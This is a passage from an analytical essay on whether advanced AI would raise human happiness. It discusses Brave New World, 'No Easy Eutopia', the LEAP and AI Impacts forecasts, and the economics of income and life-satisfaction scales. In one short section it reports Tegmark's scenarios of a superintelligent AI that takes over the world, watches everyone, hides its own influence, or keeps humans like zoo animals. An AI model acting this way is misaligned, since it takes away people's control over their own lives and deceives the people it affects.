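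Huxley gives the defence of this society to Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe. Mond argues with John, called the Savage, who grew up outside the World State on a reservation with a volume of Shakespeare. Mond admits that his society has given up great art, open scientific inquiry and religion, because tragedy needs unstable lives and new discoveries disturb settled ones. In exchange, he says, there is no war or poverty, and people are happy: "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". John claims the right to be unhappy, and Mond replies that this includes the right to disease, hunger and the fear of tomorrow.

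Mond also argues against the shorter working day that Keynes predicted. The lower castes work seven and a half hours a day, although technology could halve that. Mond says the Controllers once gave all of Ireland a four-hour day, which led to unrest and a sharp rise in soma use. This experiment is fictional and proves nothing about leisure, particularly since the workers had never had a chance to learn how to use free time.

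Mond's defence of the World State is stronger than it first looks. A hedonist can object to little except the unhappiness of its misfits. A simple desire theory also gives little reason to object, because the state satisfies people's desires by choosing which ones they have. Objective list theories give the clearest grounds for complaint, because people in the World State lack knowledge, achievement, autonomy and deep friendships. The novel cannot settle the philosophical question of whether a contented life can be bad for the person living it. But Mond also assumes that people must choose between comfort and everything else, and John never properly challenges this. Amodei's cures for depression and infectious disease, if they worked, would remove much of the misery on Mond's list without a caste system.

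Placation here means keeping people content and occupied without regard to whether their lives are good in other ways. Mond, in *Brave New World*, does this deliberately to keep society stable. The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI in *Life 3.0* (2017), and several show other ways people might end up comfortable and powerless.

In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, a superintelligent AI has ended poverty and disease and runs the world according to a fairly rich idea of human flourishing. It divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including sectors for learning, art, pleasure and religious devotion, and people can move between them. The AI watches everybody and enforces the rules. This resembles Nozick's framework of many communities, except that nobody can change the framework. Some inhabitants find their lives pleasant but pointless,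 because they face only the challenges that the AI has left for them. In a variant, the "protector god", the AI hides its help so well that many people doubt the AI exists, which preserves their feeling of being in charge.

In Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, an AI keeps some humans alive for its own purposes, as people keep rare animals. It feeds them and treats their illnesses, but they know what has happened to them and resent it. A survey would easily distinguish this world from Huxley's, because the people in the zoo would place themselves low on the Cantril ladder, while most citizens of the World State would place themselves near the top.

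The bookkeeper could reach a similarly comfortable position through her own choices, without a Controller or a zookeeper, if talking to the assistant were always the easiest thing to do each evening.

### The argument of "No Easy Eutopia"

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in the Better Futures series, argues more generally that a pleasant future could fall far short of what was possible. It uses a scale of value on which extinction is 0 and the "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A "mostly-great" future scores above 0.5, and a eutopia scores above 0.9. The scores are based on gambles, so rating a future below 0.5 means judging that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

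For the conclusion to hold, many pleasant futures would have to be worse than that coin toss. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this is not intuitively obvious. They ask the reader to picture a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like, with no war and hardly any animal suffering. Someone with an easygoing view would call it at least mostly great.

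Their first premise is that such a world could still contain a serious moral flaw. People might hold the wrong theory of wellbeing, for instance. A civilisation that can design new kinds of beings would have to choose between the three main theories, a choice people can mostly avoid today. It might fill the world with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy or growth. If an objective list theory is true, that world would lack almost everything worth having. It might instead choose a world of striving, friendship and art, which would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss if hedonism is true. People might also mistreat digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences as they now ban most recreational drugs, or make everybody alike.

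They add that flaws of this size are common and hard to see. Slavery did not look wrong to many who lived with it. Today, people of most moral outlooks, whether religious, conservative, socialist or environmentalist, also see a moral catastrophe in the present world, although they disagree about which one. This supports the premise less than it seems to, because the outlooks contradict one another and at most some of them can be right about the catastrophe. It does show that a society can be badly wrong by a standard that many of its members do not share.

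The argument depends most on its next premise, that one serious flaw can destroy most of the value of an otherwise excellent future, because value behaves like a product of several factors rather than a sum. If so, few of the futures people might drift into are mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude only that abundance and freedom will not automatically lead to a great future, not that such a future is unlikely. People might reach a great future by aiming at it, just as engineers build aeroplanes even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

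### Whether value multiplies

Suppose that five things determine how good a future is, say happiness, freedom, knowledge, relationships and variety, and that a future scores 60 per cent on each. If value is the average of the five scores, the future is worth 60 per cent of the ideal. If value is their product, the same mediocre scores make it worth only 0.6⁵, or just under 8 per cent of the ideal.

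Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar toy model. They draw each factor's score independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The expected average stays at 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected product halves with each one added, and with five it is about 0.03. A single low score can make the product small even when the average is high. In their example of six factors, five score 0.87 or more and the other scores 0.03, which gives an average of 0.78 and a product of 0.02.

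The 8 per cent is measured against a perfect future, which may be out of reach. In the random model with five factors, even a future at the 99.9th percentile scores only about 0.48. A future that scores 60 per cent on every factor is worth about 16 per cent of that, which is still poor but double the first figure.

Multiplication captures something that adding up separate scores misses. A world of happy, free people who are all copies of one person seems much worse than a list with one missing item would suggest. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention someone whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression. Her wellbeing may be far below that of otherwise similar people without depression, because the illness spoils her enjoyment of everything else.

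But they suggest that her wellbeing might be close to the median person's. This is a large loss, but it leaves her wellbeing far above zero. Strict multiplication would imply that a life or a world that scores zero on one factor is worth nothing, however good the rest is. The bookkeeper has achieved almost nothing since she lost her job, but few people would say that her life is therefore no better for her than no life at all.

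The result also depends on how one divides life into factors. If relationships are split into friendship and family, each scored at 60 per cent, there are six factors and the product drops from 7.8 to 4.7 per cent, although nobody's life has changed. The average stays at 60 per cent. A defender of the model could adjust the scores when a factor is split, but would then need a reason to prefer one list and set of scores over another, and the toy version doesn't provide one.

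The expected product of 0.03 depends on the five random factors being independent, but free societies may also tend to know more and have better relationships. If the factors always rose and fell together, the expected product would be one sixth, and good outcomes would be much less rare.

One compromise is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. For the six-factor example it is 0.53, between the average of 0.78 and the product of 0.02. A low score still reduces the result a great deal, but adding more factors no longer pushes it towards zero. A score of exactly zero on any factor still makes the result zero. The essay doesn't rule this method out, and for a single life it seems closer to how most people would judge the case of the woman with depression.

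Another way to resist the conclusion is to put an upper limit on value. On this bounded view, the first good lives add a lot, and later ones add less and less as the total approaches the limit. If the limit is fairly low, common-sense utopia is already close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give that utopia an illustrative score of 0.8 on such a view, and 0.0001 on an unbounded view, where value keeps growing with the number of good lives.

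They think most bounded views are as demanding as unbounded ones. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, then everything humanity does is a tiny step along the curve. The curve is almost straight over such a short distance, so more is still better without any noticeable limit. A bounded view can avoid this by counting only the difference that humanity makes. But if it then limits good and bad things separately, and treats the two alike, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would fail to be mostly great if one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad things, because that amounts to a whole star system of them.

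The forgiving version subtracts the bad from the good before it applies the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this makes the verdict absurdly sensitive to small changes. A million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by happiness elsewhere, would count as no better than extinction, and one more happy solar system would make the whole future mostly great. This is a serious problem for a theory of all possible futures. It has little force against the narrower claim that billions of people living well on Earth would be a very good outcome, because the problem arises only with quantities of misery that no such future contains.

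### The value of the future and the wellbeing of people in it

The very low scores in the essay mostly reflect size. On the view that value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would reach one twenty-billionth of the best feasible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Everyone in it could be as well off as a person can be. The future would be poor only in the sense that there could have been vastly more such people.

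Measuring futures as fractions of the best future can therefore mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter, apparently Moorhouse himself, says this way of measuring has a "missing mood". Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score no higher than a hundred-thousandth of the best future, which makes it sound barren.

Two parts of the essay concern how well individual lives go. One is the disagreement about happiness machines, which is about what is good for a person, not how many people there are. The other is a warning that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. As in Bostrom's plastic utopia, asking them how they felt would reveal nothing wrong. The conditioning of babies with electric shocks in Huxley's Brave New World is a crude version of this.

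MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and that committing to one now would be a great mistake. Instead of describing a better utopia, he proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can thrive, and people make major decisions after careful thought, so that they can still find out what is best and move towards it. Mond, by contrast, suppresses this kind of inquiry. In one scene he admires a new theory of biology but forbids its publication because it might lead people to think that life has some purpose beyond happiness.

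## What forecasters expect to happen to happiness

Forecasters have tried to predict what people will say when pollsters ask how their lives are going, which is a narrower question than MacAskill's. In the most detailed attempt so far, from the summer of 2026, they expected rapid AI progress to make people healthier and richer but to leave their answers almost unchanged.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people whose forecasts were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. In the tenth survey, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, all three groups forecast the benefits of AI under different speeds of progress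 up to the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days and outperform any human software engineer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these median forecasts for the rapid scenario:

| Measure | People covered | Recent figure | Forecast | Year |
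|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | World | 2.5 million (2023) | 500,000 | 2050 |
| Life expectancy | United States | 79 | 95 | 2100 |
| Annual economic growth | Advanced economies | about 2% | 5% | 2050 |
| Annual economic growth | Developing economies | 4.4% (2025) | close to 6% | 2050 |
| Average on the Cantril ladder | World | 5.44 (2025) | about 5.5 to 5.6 | 2040 |

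The speed of AI progress makes a large difference to the health forecasts. With slow progress, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from the three diseases in 2050 and an American life expectancy of 85 in 2100. The speed makes almost no difference to the ladder forecasts. Most groups gave a median of about 5.5 to 5.6 for 2040 in every scenario, and no group's median exceeded 6.1 in any of them. The average would rise from 5.44 to 5.55 if one person in nine moved up a single step, and to 6.1 if two in three did.

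The forecasts in the table are for different people at different times, so they don't form the paradox that the title of the institute's post suggests. The life expectancy of 95 is for Americans in 2100, while the ladder forecast is for everybody in the world in 2040, when most of the extra years of life would still be to come. The ladder average also weights countries by population, and most people live in developing economies. The panel expects growth there to be close to 6 per cent in 2050 even with rapid progress, about the same as in the 2000s. Some panellists argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty. The flat ladder forecast therefore partly reflects an expectation that AI will not make most people much richer than they would have been anyway, and it is not evidence that long-lived, wealthy Americans in 2100 would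 be dissatisfied.

The panel's rapid scenario also leads to smaller changes than those Amodei describes, which include lifespans of about 150 years and economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. The median expert gives only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow by 10 per cent or more in 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that most forecasts in the earlier surveys also fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

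The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the spring of 2026, gives forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it comes this century. The ladder forecast is for 2040, ten years earlier, when many people would probably still have jobs, so it may not cover the future of the bookkeeper, who has no job.

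### Why the panel expects little change

Panellists often pointed out that the global average has barely moved in more than a decade, through the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and a burst of inflation. Some expected flat or lower scores for other reasons, thinking that the owners of AI would keep most of the new wealth or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose".

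These explanations lead to the same number but have different implications. If people's answers are stable, there may be little anyone can do to raise them. If the gains from AI are real but go to a few people, or are offset by a loss of purpose, then the flat line is the sum of opposite effects. A government could then raise the average by sharing the money or by finding a replacement for what people got from work. We cannot tell from the median forecast which explanation the panel had in mind.

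Relying on the past record is reasonable for forecasts over a few years. Smartphones and social media reached billions of people while the global ladder average barely changed. A forecast that they would greatly raise or lower global life satisfaction would have been less accurate than a forecast of no change.

It is less convincing for a change as large as transformative AI. The shocks that panellists mentioned were all bad and mostly temporary, so they show that average satisfaction can withstand setbacks. They don't show how it would respond to a lasting improvement, or to the end of paid work, because nothing of the kind happened in those years. (A flat score could also hide real gains, if people raise their idea of the best possible life as their own lives improve.)

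### What people would want to be paid to give AI up

The panel also forecast how much Americans will value AI. Economists measure the value of a free or cheap product by willingness to accept, the payment a person would need to give it up for a given period. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put this average for adult chatbot users in the United States at about $450 a month in 2026. They expect it to reach $1,500 a month ($18,000 a year) in 2030 if AI progress is rapid.

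In experiments in 2019, people valued search engines at $17,530 a year, email at $8,414 and digital maps at $3,648. The Forecasting Research Institute warns against comparing these figures directly with its own, partly because it offered respondents higher sums to choose from. Even so, people can value a technology at thousands of dollars a year while the world's average life satisfaction stays the same.

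The forecast average of $1,500 is a poor estimate for the typical user because, as panellists noted, a minority of heavy users pull it up. For example, if nine in ten users would give up AI for $100 a month and the tenth would want $14,100, the average would be $1,500. Some panellists expected the average to fall as casual users joined.

Even for a heavy user, the payment measures how much worse life would be if they lost AI now, not how much AI has improved it. An accountant whose colleagues all use AI would want a lot of money to work without it because she would fall behind, even if she and her colleagues were no happier than accountants were in 2019. Parfit's addictive drug, which gives no pleasure, would also have a very high value by this method. The bookkeeper might refuse $1,500 a month to give up her assistant and still place herself on step 7.

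### Problems with the scenarios and the median

Critics have objected since the first survey that none of LEAP's scenarios describes AI progress stalling. Even in the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and some homes have robots that load the dishwasher. One of the researchers behind the panel replied that forecasters only choose the scenario that fits best, so the slow scenario also covers anything slower. The researcher added that other people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already arrived.

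Because of the missing scenario, the ladder forecast can't show the total effect of AI. Comparing slow with rapid progress shows only what the extra speed would add, and leaves out any changes AI makes to people's lives even in the slow scenario. The scenarios also describe what AI will be able to do in 2030, but not how many people will use it or what happens in the ten years after that. So two panellists could give the same ladder score for 2040 while imagining very different worlds.

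It is also unclear how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. The institute asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match, and on average they expected 23 per cent to choose the rapid one. The institute at first presented such shares as probabilities. A critic quoted on the *Introducing LEAP* page pointed out that someone who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of panellists will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99 per cent sure of it. The institute later corrected its wording, but readers still have no clear probability for the rapid-progress column.

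A median also hides disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions. In the ninth survey, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chances of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population and of large economies sliding into authoritarianism. A forecaster who gives such disasters a one-in-ten chance can still put 5.5 for the ladder, because that is her median forecast. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing the disasters would need the whole range.

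The published figures also call for caution because they are highlights from a longer report. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, argued that an earlier LEAP summary from the institute gave a very different picture from the full report.

### The 2022 tournament and Metaculus

The institute had asked about happiness before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts predicted threats to humanity and argued about them in teams. They were also asked to predict what percentage of Americans would tell a pollster that they were "very" or "fairly" happy. Bridget Williams, who summarised the results with the institute, writes that forecasters could see Gallup's earlier figures, in which the share had fallen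 from 91 per cent in 2008 to 86 per cent in 2019, the lowest in 71 years of polling.

The median superforecaster predicted 87 per cent for 2100, and the median expert predicted 85 per cent. In a separate survey, college graduates, mostly British and American, gave a median answer of 80 per cent to the same question. Each group expected about the same figure for 2050.

The experts and superforecasters thus stayed within a point of the last figure they had seen. Teams disagreed about whether living standards would rise or fall, but some thought this hardly mattered because self-reported happiness is generally stable. They also disagreed about whether the fall since 2008 was the start of a trend or just noise. If it continued at the same rate, only about 49 per cent of Americans would call themselves happy in 2100. Compared with that, even the more pessimistic graduates mostly expected stability.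 They gave no reasons for expecting a decline.

This is weaker evidence about AI than the LEAP forecast. The tournament took place just before the release of ChatGPT, and the happiness question made no assumption about AI progress, so forecasters had to give a single percentage that covered every future they thought possible, including those in which AI changed little. The question is also coarse. Someone who goes from "very happy" to "fairly happy" still counts as happy, so the percentage could hold steady while many people became less happy.

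One public forecast does assume that AGI arrives. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update predictions, will_aldred (2024) asked *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* On 9 November 2025, the estimate from 47 forecasters was 5.18. If this is a score on the ladder's scale from 0 to 10, as its size suggests, it is about a quarter of a point below the world average for 2025, and these forecasters expect people to be slightly less satisfied with their lives five years after AGI than they are now.

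On a companion question, 88 forecasters gave a 65 per cent chance that radical life extension would be widely available at the same point, five years after AGI. Together, the two estimates resemble LEAP's picture of better health without more happiness, but are much more extreme. Neither deserves much weight. Only 47 volunteers answered the happiness question, so a few newcomers with strong views could shift the estimate. Metaculus plans to settle that question in January 2036, which will be at least five years after AGI only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031.

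### AI researchers on flourishing

Surveys of AI researchers are much larger, but they ask about happiness only indirectly. The research group AI Impacts has run four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal took part in the third, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

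The median researcher gave the best outcome a 10 per cent chance, down from 20 per cent in 2016. The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent in both years. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 5 per cent chance.

The 10 per cent is not a forecast of happiness, because Grace and colleagues offered flourishing as an example of an extremely good outcome and did not define it. One researcher may have pictured the end of cancer and another a world of closer friendships and wiser politics. The first could expect an extremely good future and still agree with LEAP's forecast that ladder scores will hardly change.

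The researchers also rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Deepfakes and other false information came first, with 86 per cent expressing substantial or extreme concern. People spending less time with each other and more with AI came eighth. The possibility that near-full automation would leave people struggling to find meaning in their lives came last, although more than 30 per cent still expressed substantial or extreme concern about it.

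This apparent reassurance about meaning may mostly reflect when the researchers expect automation to happen. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116. Someone who accepts that date has little reason to worry about near-full automation in the next thirty years, however bad she thinks it would be. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that answers to their question do not separate how likely a development is from how harmful it would be.

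The date depends heavily on the wording of the question. When the question was about every task rather than every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2047, almost seventy years earlier, even though an occupation seems to be just a set of tasks. A different description of the best outcome might well have changed the 10 per cent figure too.

AI Impacts published the results of its fourth survey in September 2026, when they were more than eighteen months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. The forecast date for every task had moved earlier, to 2042, and the date for every occupation to 2098. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The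 report gives no new figure for flourishing.

Only about a tenth of the researchers replied to that survey. Fifteen per cent had replied in 2023, and a reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers unworried about AI had been less likely to open the invitation. Grace and colleagues had checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but within a group, such as junior or senior researchers, people with different opinions could still have responded at different rates.

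People outside the AI field may be less hopeful than those inside it. Portfolio also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. It is hard to know whose view to prefer about happiness, because the experts know more about AI but other adults know at least as much about what makes their own lives go well.

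### Expert essays from Elon University

The loss of purpose, which AI researchers ranked last, is much more prominent in the work of Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which invites experts to write about what digital technology will do to people. For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), the center asked about human traits and abilities, including people's sense of identity, meaning and purpose. In *Experts' views on being human in 2035*, one contributor predicted that "many will find themselves without purpose and this will harm well-being". Another, the book editor Maja Vujovic, expected people to find the constant presence of AI draining, and eventually to push back and demand limits.

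The following year's collection, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), focused on what to do about such dangers. Contributors called for radical changes to institutions and social structures.

The center describes those it consults as "thoughtful and far-sighted experts". They are not a representative sample of experts or any other group, and people with strong views are presumably more willing to write an essay. The collections are useful because they include people's reasons, which a ladder score for 2040 leaves out, but they cannot show how many experts share a fear. Vujovic, for example, suggests that users might rebel against AI before it wore them down. The contrast between these experts and the AI researchers may also come from the questions, since the center asked directly about purpose, while the researchers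 were comparing it with engineered viruses and dictatorship.

### Forecasts that nobody has been able to check

None of these groups has a record of predicting happiness decades ahead. Superforecasters earned their name mostly on political and economic questions that closed within a year or so. An expert on AI may know what machines will be able to do in 2040 without knowing how people will feel about it. Gallup's ladder series is only about twenty years old, so there has been time for just one complete fifteen-year forecast, which is too few to show how accurate such forecasts usually are.

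On other questions, the tournament's forecasters made predictions that went far beyond the evidence. Experts were asked when 90 per cent of Americans would first say that they wished they had been born in an earlier generation, and their median answer was the year 2500.

The LEAP forecast can be checked before 2040 because Gallup repeats its question every year. If AI progress is rapid and the global average is already well above 5.6 in the early 2030s, the panel will have been wrong to expect little change. An average still near 5.5 would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that AI had done little for people's lives or that the ladder didn't measure what it had done.

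## Happiness: what income buys and what a 0 to 10 scale can show

The LEAP panel expects the world to grow richer by 2040 while its average score on the Cantril ladder barely changes. Economists have argued for fifty years about whether growth usually leaves average happiness almost unchanged.

In the early 1970s the American economist Richard Easterlin noticed that the richer people in a country were happier than the poorer ones in any given year, but that average happiness did not rise as incomes grew over several decades. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. Easterlin concluded from it in 1995 that raising everyone's income would not make everyone happier.

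He offered two explanations. People may judge their income against other people's, in which case growth that raises everyone's income leaves them about as happy as before. They may also get used to what they have and start wanting more, so that what they have always falls short of what they want. If either explanation is right, an AI boom that made everyone ten times richer would do little for their happiness.

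Stevenson disputes the paradox, drawing on her work with the economists Justin Wolfers and Daniel Sacks. She finds that richer people are happier in every country, that richer countries are happier than poorer ones, and that countries tend to become happier as their economies grow. Across countries, the correlation between average life satisfaction and the logarithm of national income per person is about 0.8. Nobody has data on the incomes that Amodei imagines, and although Stevenson finds no income at which further gains stop mattering, she says such a point could exist.

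The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Clark and Senik (2010), in *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, say the remaining question is whether the link between growth and happiness over time is "too small to matter". The link also varies by place. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, note that life evaluations have been flat in most rich countries and in fast-growing India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe.

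### What a doubling of income predicts

Stevenson's claim amounts to an equation:

ladder score = a + b × ln(income)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is a constant, and b is the slope, which sets how much the score rises with the logarithm of income. Because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, every doubling of income adds the same amount to the score, about 0.69 times b.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) estimates how answers to the ladder question rise with income in the United States. It uses 1.2 million answers that Gallup collected between 2008 and 2017, and compares people alike in age, education, employment and family. The slope was 0.402 steps per unit of the natural log of income, so someone with twice the income of an otherwise similar person stood, on average, 0.402 × 0.69 = 0.28 steps higher. That gap is the same between $30,000 and $60,000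 as between $300,000 and $600,000. A difference of one whole step corresponds to about twelve times the income.

With a slope this small, both sides of the Easterlin dispute are arguing about fractions of a step. American income per person almost tripled between 1959 and 2008, for which the equation predicts a rise of a little over 0.4. The American ladder averages that Prati and Senik assembled for those years show no clear trend within any one source. They rose from 6.58 to 7.28 overall, but half a step of that came between 2005 and 2006, when the figures switch from one Gallup survey to another. Between 1959 and 1989, before the first change of source, the average fell from 6.58 to 6.44. If income grew at an even pace, the equation predicts a rise of about a quarter of a step over those thirty years, and the surveys were large enough to detect one. So Easterlin is right about the United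 States, and Stevenson and Wolfers themselves treat it as an exception.

The equation also gives a different view of the panel's forecast. Starting from the world average of 5.44 in 2025, it predicts the following for 2040:

| Yearly growth in income per person | Income in 2040, as a multiple of 2025 | Predicted ladder average in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 5.50 |
| 3% | 1.6 | 5.62 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 5.73 |
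| 10% | 4.2 | 6.01 |
| 20% | 15.4 | 6.54 |

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's reported medians are between 5.5 and 5.6, which is what the equation gives for growth of 1 to 3 per cent. A forecaster who accepted everything Stevenson says about income could therefore have forecast 5.6. She would have needed a higher figure for rapid AI progress, and the panel hardly raised its own, but increasing growth from 3 to 5 per cent adds only about a tenth of a step by 2040. Only growth rates like those in Amodei's essay would produce a rise noticeable on a graph.

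These predictions are rough. They apply an American slope to the whole world and assume that everyone's income grows at the same rate. The slope comes from comparing people, so part of it may reflect the pleasure of being better off than others, which growth cannot provide if everyone's income rises. Being cheerful may also help people earn more. Both would make the predictions too high. On the other hand, income can help people get an education or keep a family together, and comparing only people who are alike in these respects leaves out those benefits. Barrington-Leigh (2018), in *A critique of the econometrics of happiness*, adds that some respondents find a 0 to 10 scale hard to use. Correcting for this in Canadian data, he finds larger effects of income and education than the standard method does.

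In the same regression, unemployed Americans stood 0.66 of a step lower than otherwise similar people with the same income, a gap that may matter more for a future without jobs. Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for it. If losing her job affected the bookkeeper as unemployment affects people now, doubling her income would make up less than half of the loss. Losing her job might well affect her less, since she is not looking for work and many of her neighbours may have stopped working too. No survey has yet covered a society where not working is normal.

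### Rising incomes and falling happiness

Stevenson reports that since the early 1990s, the share of Americans who call themselves "very happy" has fallen and the share who say they are "not too happy" has grown. She suspects this is partly because most of the new income went to people who were already well off. At the slope above, an extra $20,000 a year raises someone who has $20,000 by 0.28 of a step, and someone who has $200,000 by only 0.04. This difference is a strong reason to care about who receives the gains from AI. But unequal gains could explain only a slow rise in happiness, not a fall, unless poorer people lost income.

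Something else must have got worse, and Stevenson points to people's social lives. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of the drop came before the pandemic. One in three now reports being lonely. These trends coincide with the fall in happiness but do not prove that loneliness caused it. Her general point does not depend on loneliness being the cause. The equation describes the effect of income when everything else stays the same, so a technology that raised incomes while keeping people apart could leave them less happy overall.

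Higher income might improve how people rate their lives more than how they feel from hour to hour. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that emotional wellbeing stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask people at random moments how they felt, later found no such ceiling. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed his data together and found that happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income for most people, and rose faster at high incomes among the happiest. It levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so, at around $100,000. They suggested that money does not relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement or depression.

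All of this evidence is correlational. Giving people money is a more direct test. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults in the United States to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month. At first, the group receiving $1,000 felt much less stress and had less trouble affording food, but these benefits faded. Their mental health was no better than the comparison group's after the first year, and by the second year the estimates ruled out even very small improvements.

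Marinescu cites the trial as evidence that giving people more income need not raise their wellbeing in the long run. The result fits poorly with Easterlin's idea that people care about relative income, because the recipients became richer than similar people around them and should have gained more than they would from general growth. It fits better with the idea that people get used to money. But the recipients knew that the payments would stop. A person with a guaranteed income for life might leave a bad job or move house, and might feel differently in the second year. Another limitation is that the trial measured mental health, and someone can think her life has improved without being any less anxious.

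### Whether the steps are equal

Every calculation so far has assumed that the steps of the ladder are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, object that nobody knows whether this is true, and that unless we know, we cannot say which of two groups is happier on average.

A happiness survey may not show which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose the survey offers three answers: not too happy, pretty happy and very happy. Everyone in group A chooses the middle answer, while half of group B choose the bottom answer and half the top. If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, both groups average 1. But if the distance from pretty happy to very happy is twice the distance from not too happy to pretty happy, the right scores are 0, 1 and 3, and group B has the higher average, 1.5 to 1. If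 the lower distance is twice the upper one, the right scores are 0, 2 and 3, and group A has the higher average, 2 to 1.5. The survey gives only the order of the answers, and all three scorings preserve it, so the survey can't show which scoring is right.

Bond and Lang show that the problem extends beyond exact ties. Without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, we can rank group A above group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer and nobody in B gives the highest, and even that is not quite enough. Real groups almost never meet this condition. Researchers therefore tend to assume that happiness follows a bell curve within each group, but this settles the ranking only if the two curves have exactly the same spread.

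If the spreads differ, one can stretch the upper part of the scale by replacing each level of happiness h with exp(c × h), where a larger c means more stretching. The group's average becomes

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

where μ is its original average and σ its spread. Because c is squared in the second term, the group with the wider spread comes out ahead once c is large enough, even if it started behind. Stretching the lower part of the scale has the opposite effect and favours the group with the narrower spread.

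Bond and Lang's empirical appendix to the article, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), applies this to the Easterlin paradox. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, higher national income went with slightly lower average happiness, but also with a smaller spread. The richer America of later years therefore slightly resembled group A, and the earlier America group B. If we stretch the bottom of the scale, so that escaping misery counts for more than moving from pretty happy to very happy, Americans became happier as the country grew richer. Making this result statistically significant takes more than three times as much stretching as making it positive, so it is weak evidence that growth helped. It is better evidence that the paradox, in this data, depends on an assumption about the scale.

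Bond and Lang also doubt that different groups use the answer options in the same way. They rejected this assumption in every survey that offered enough options to test it.

### How much this undermines the findings

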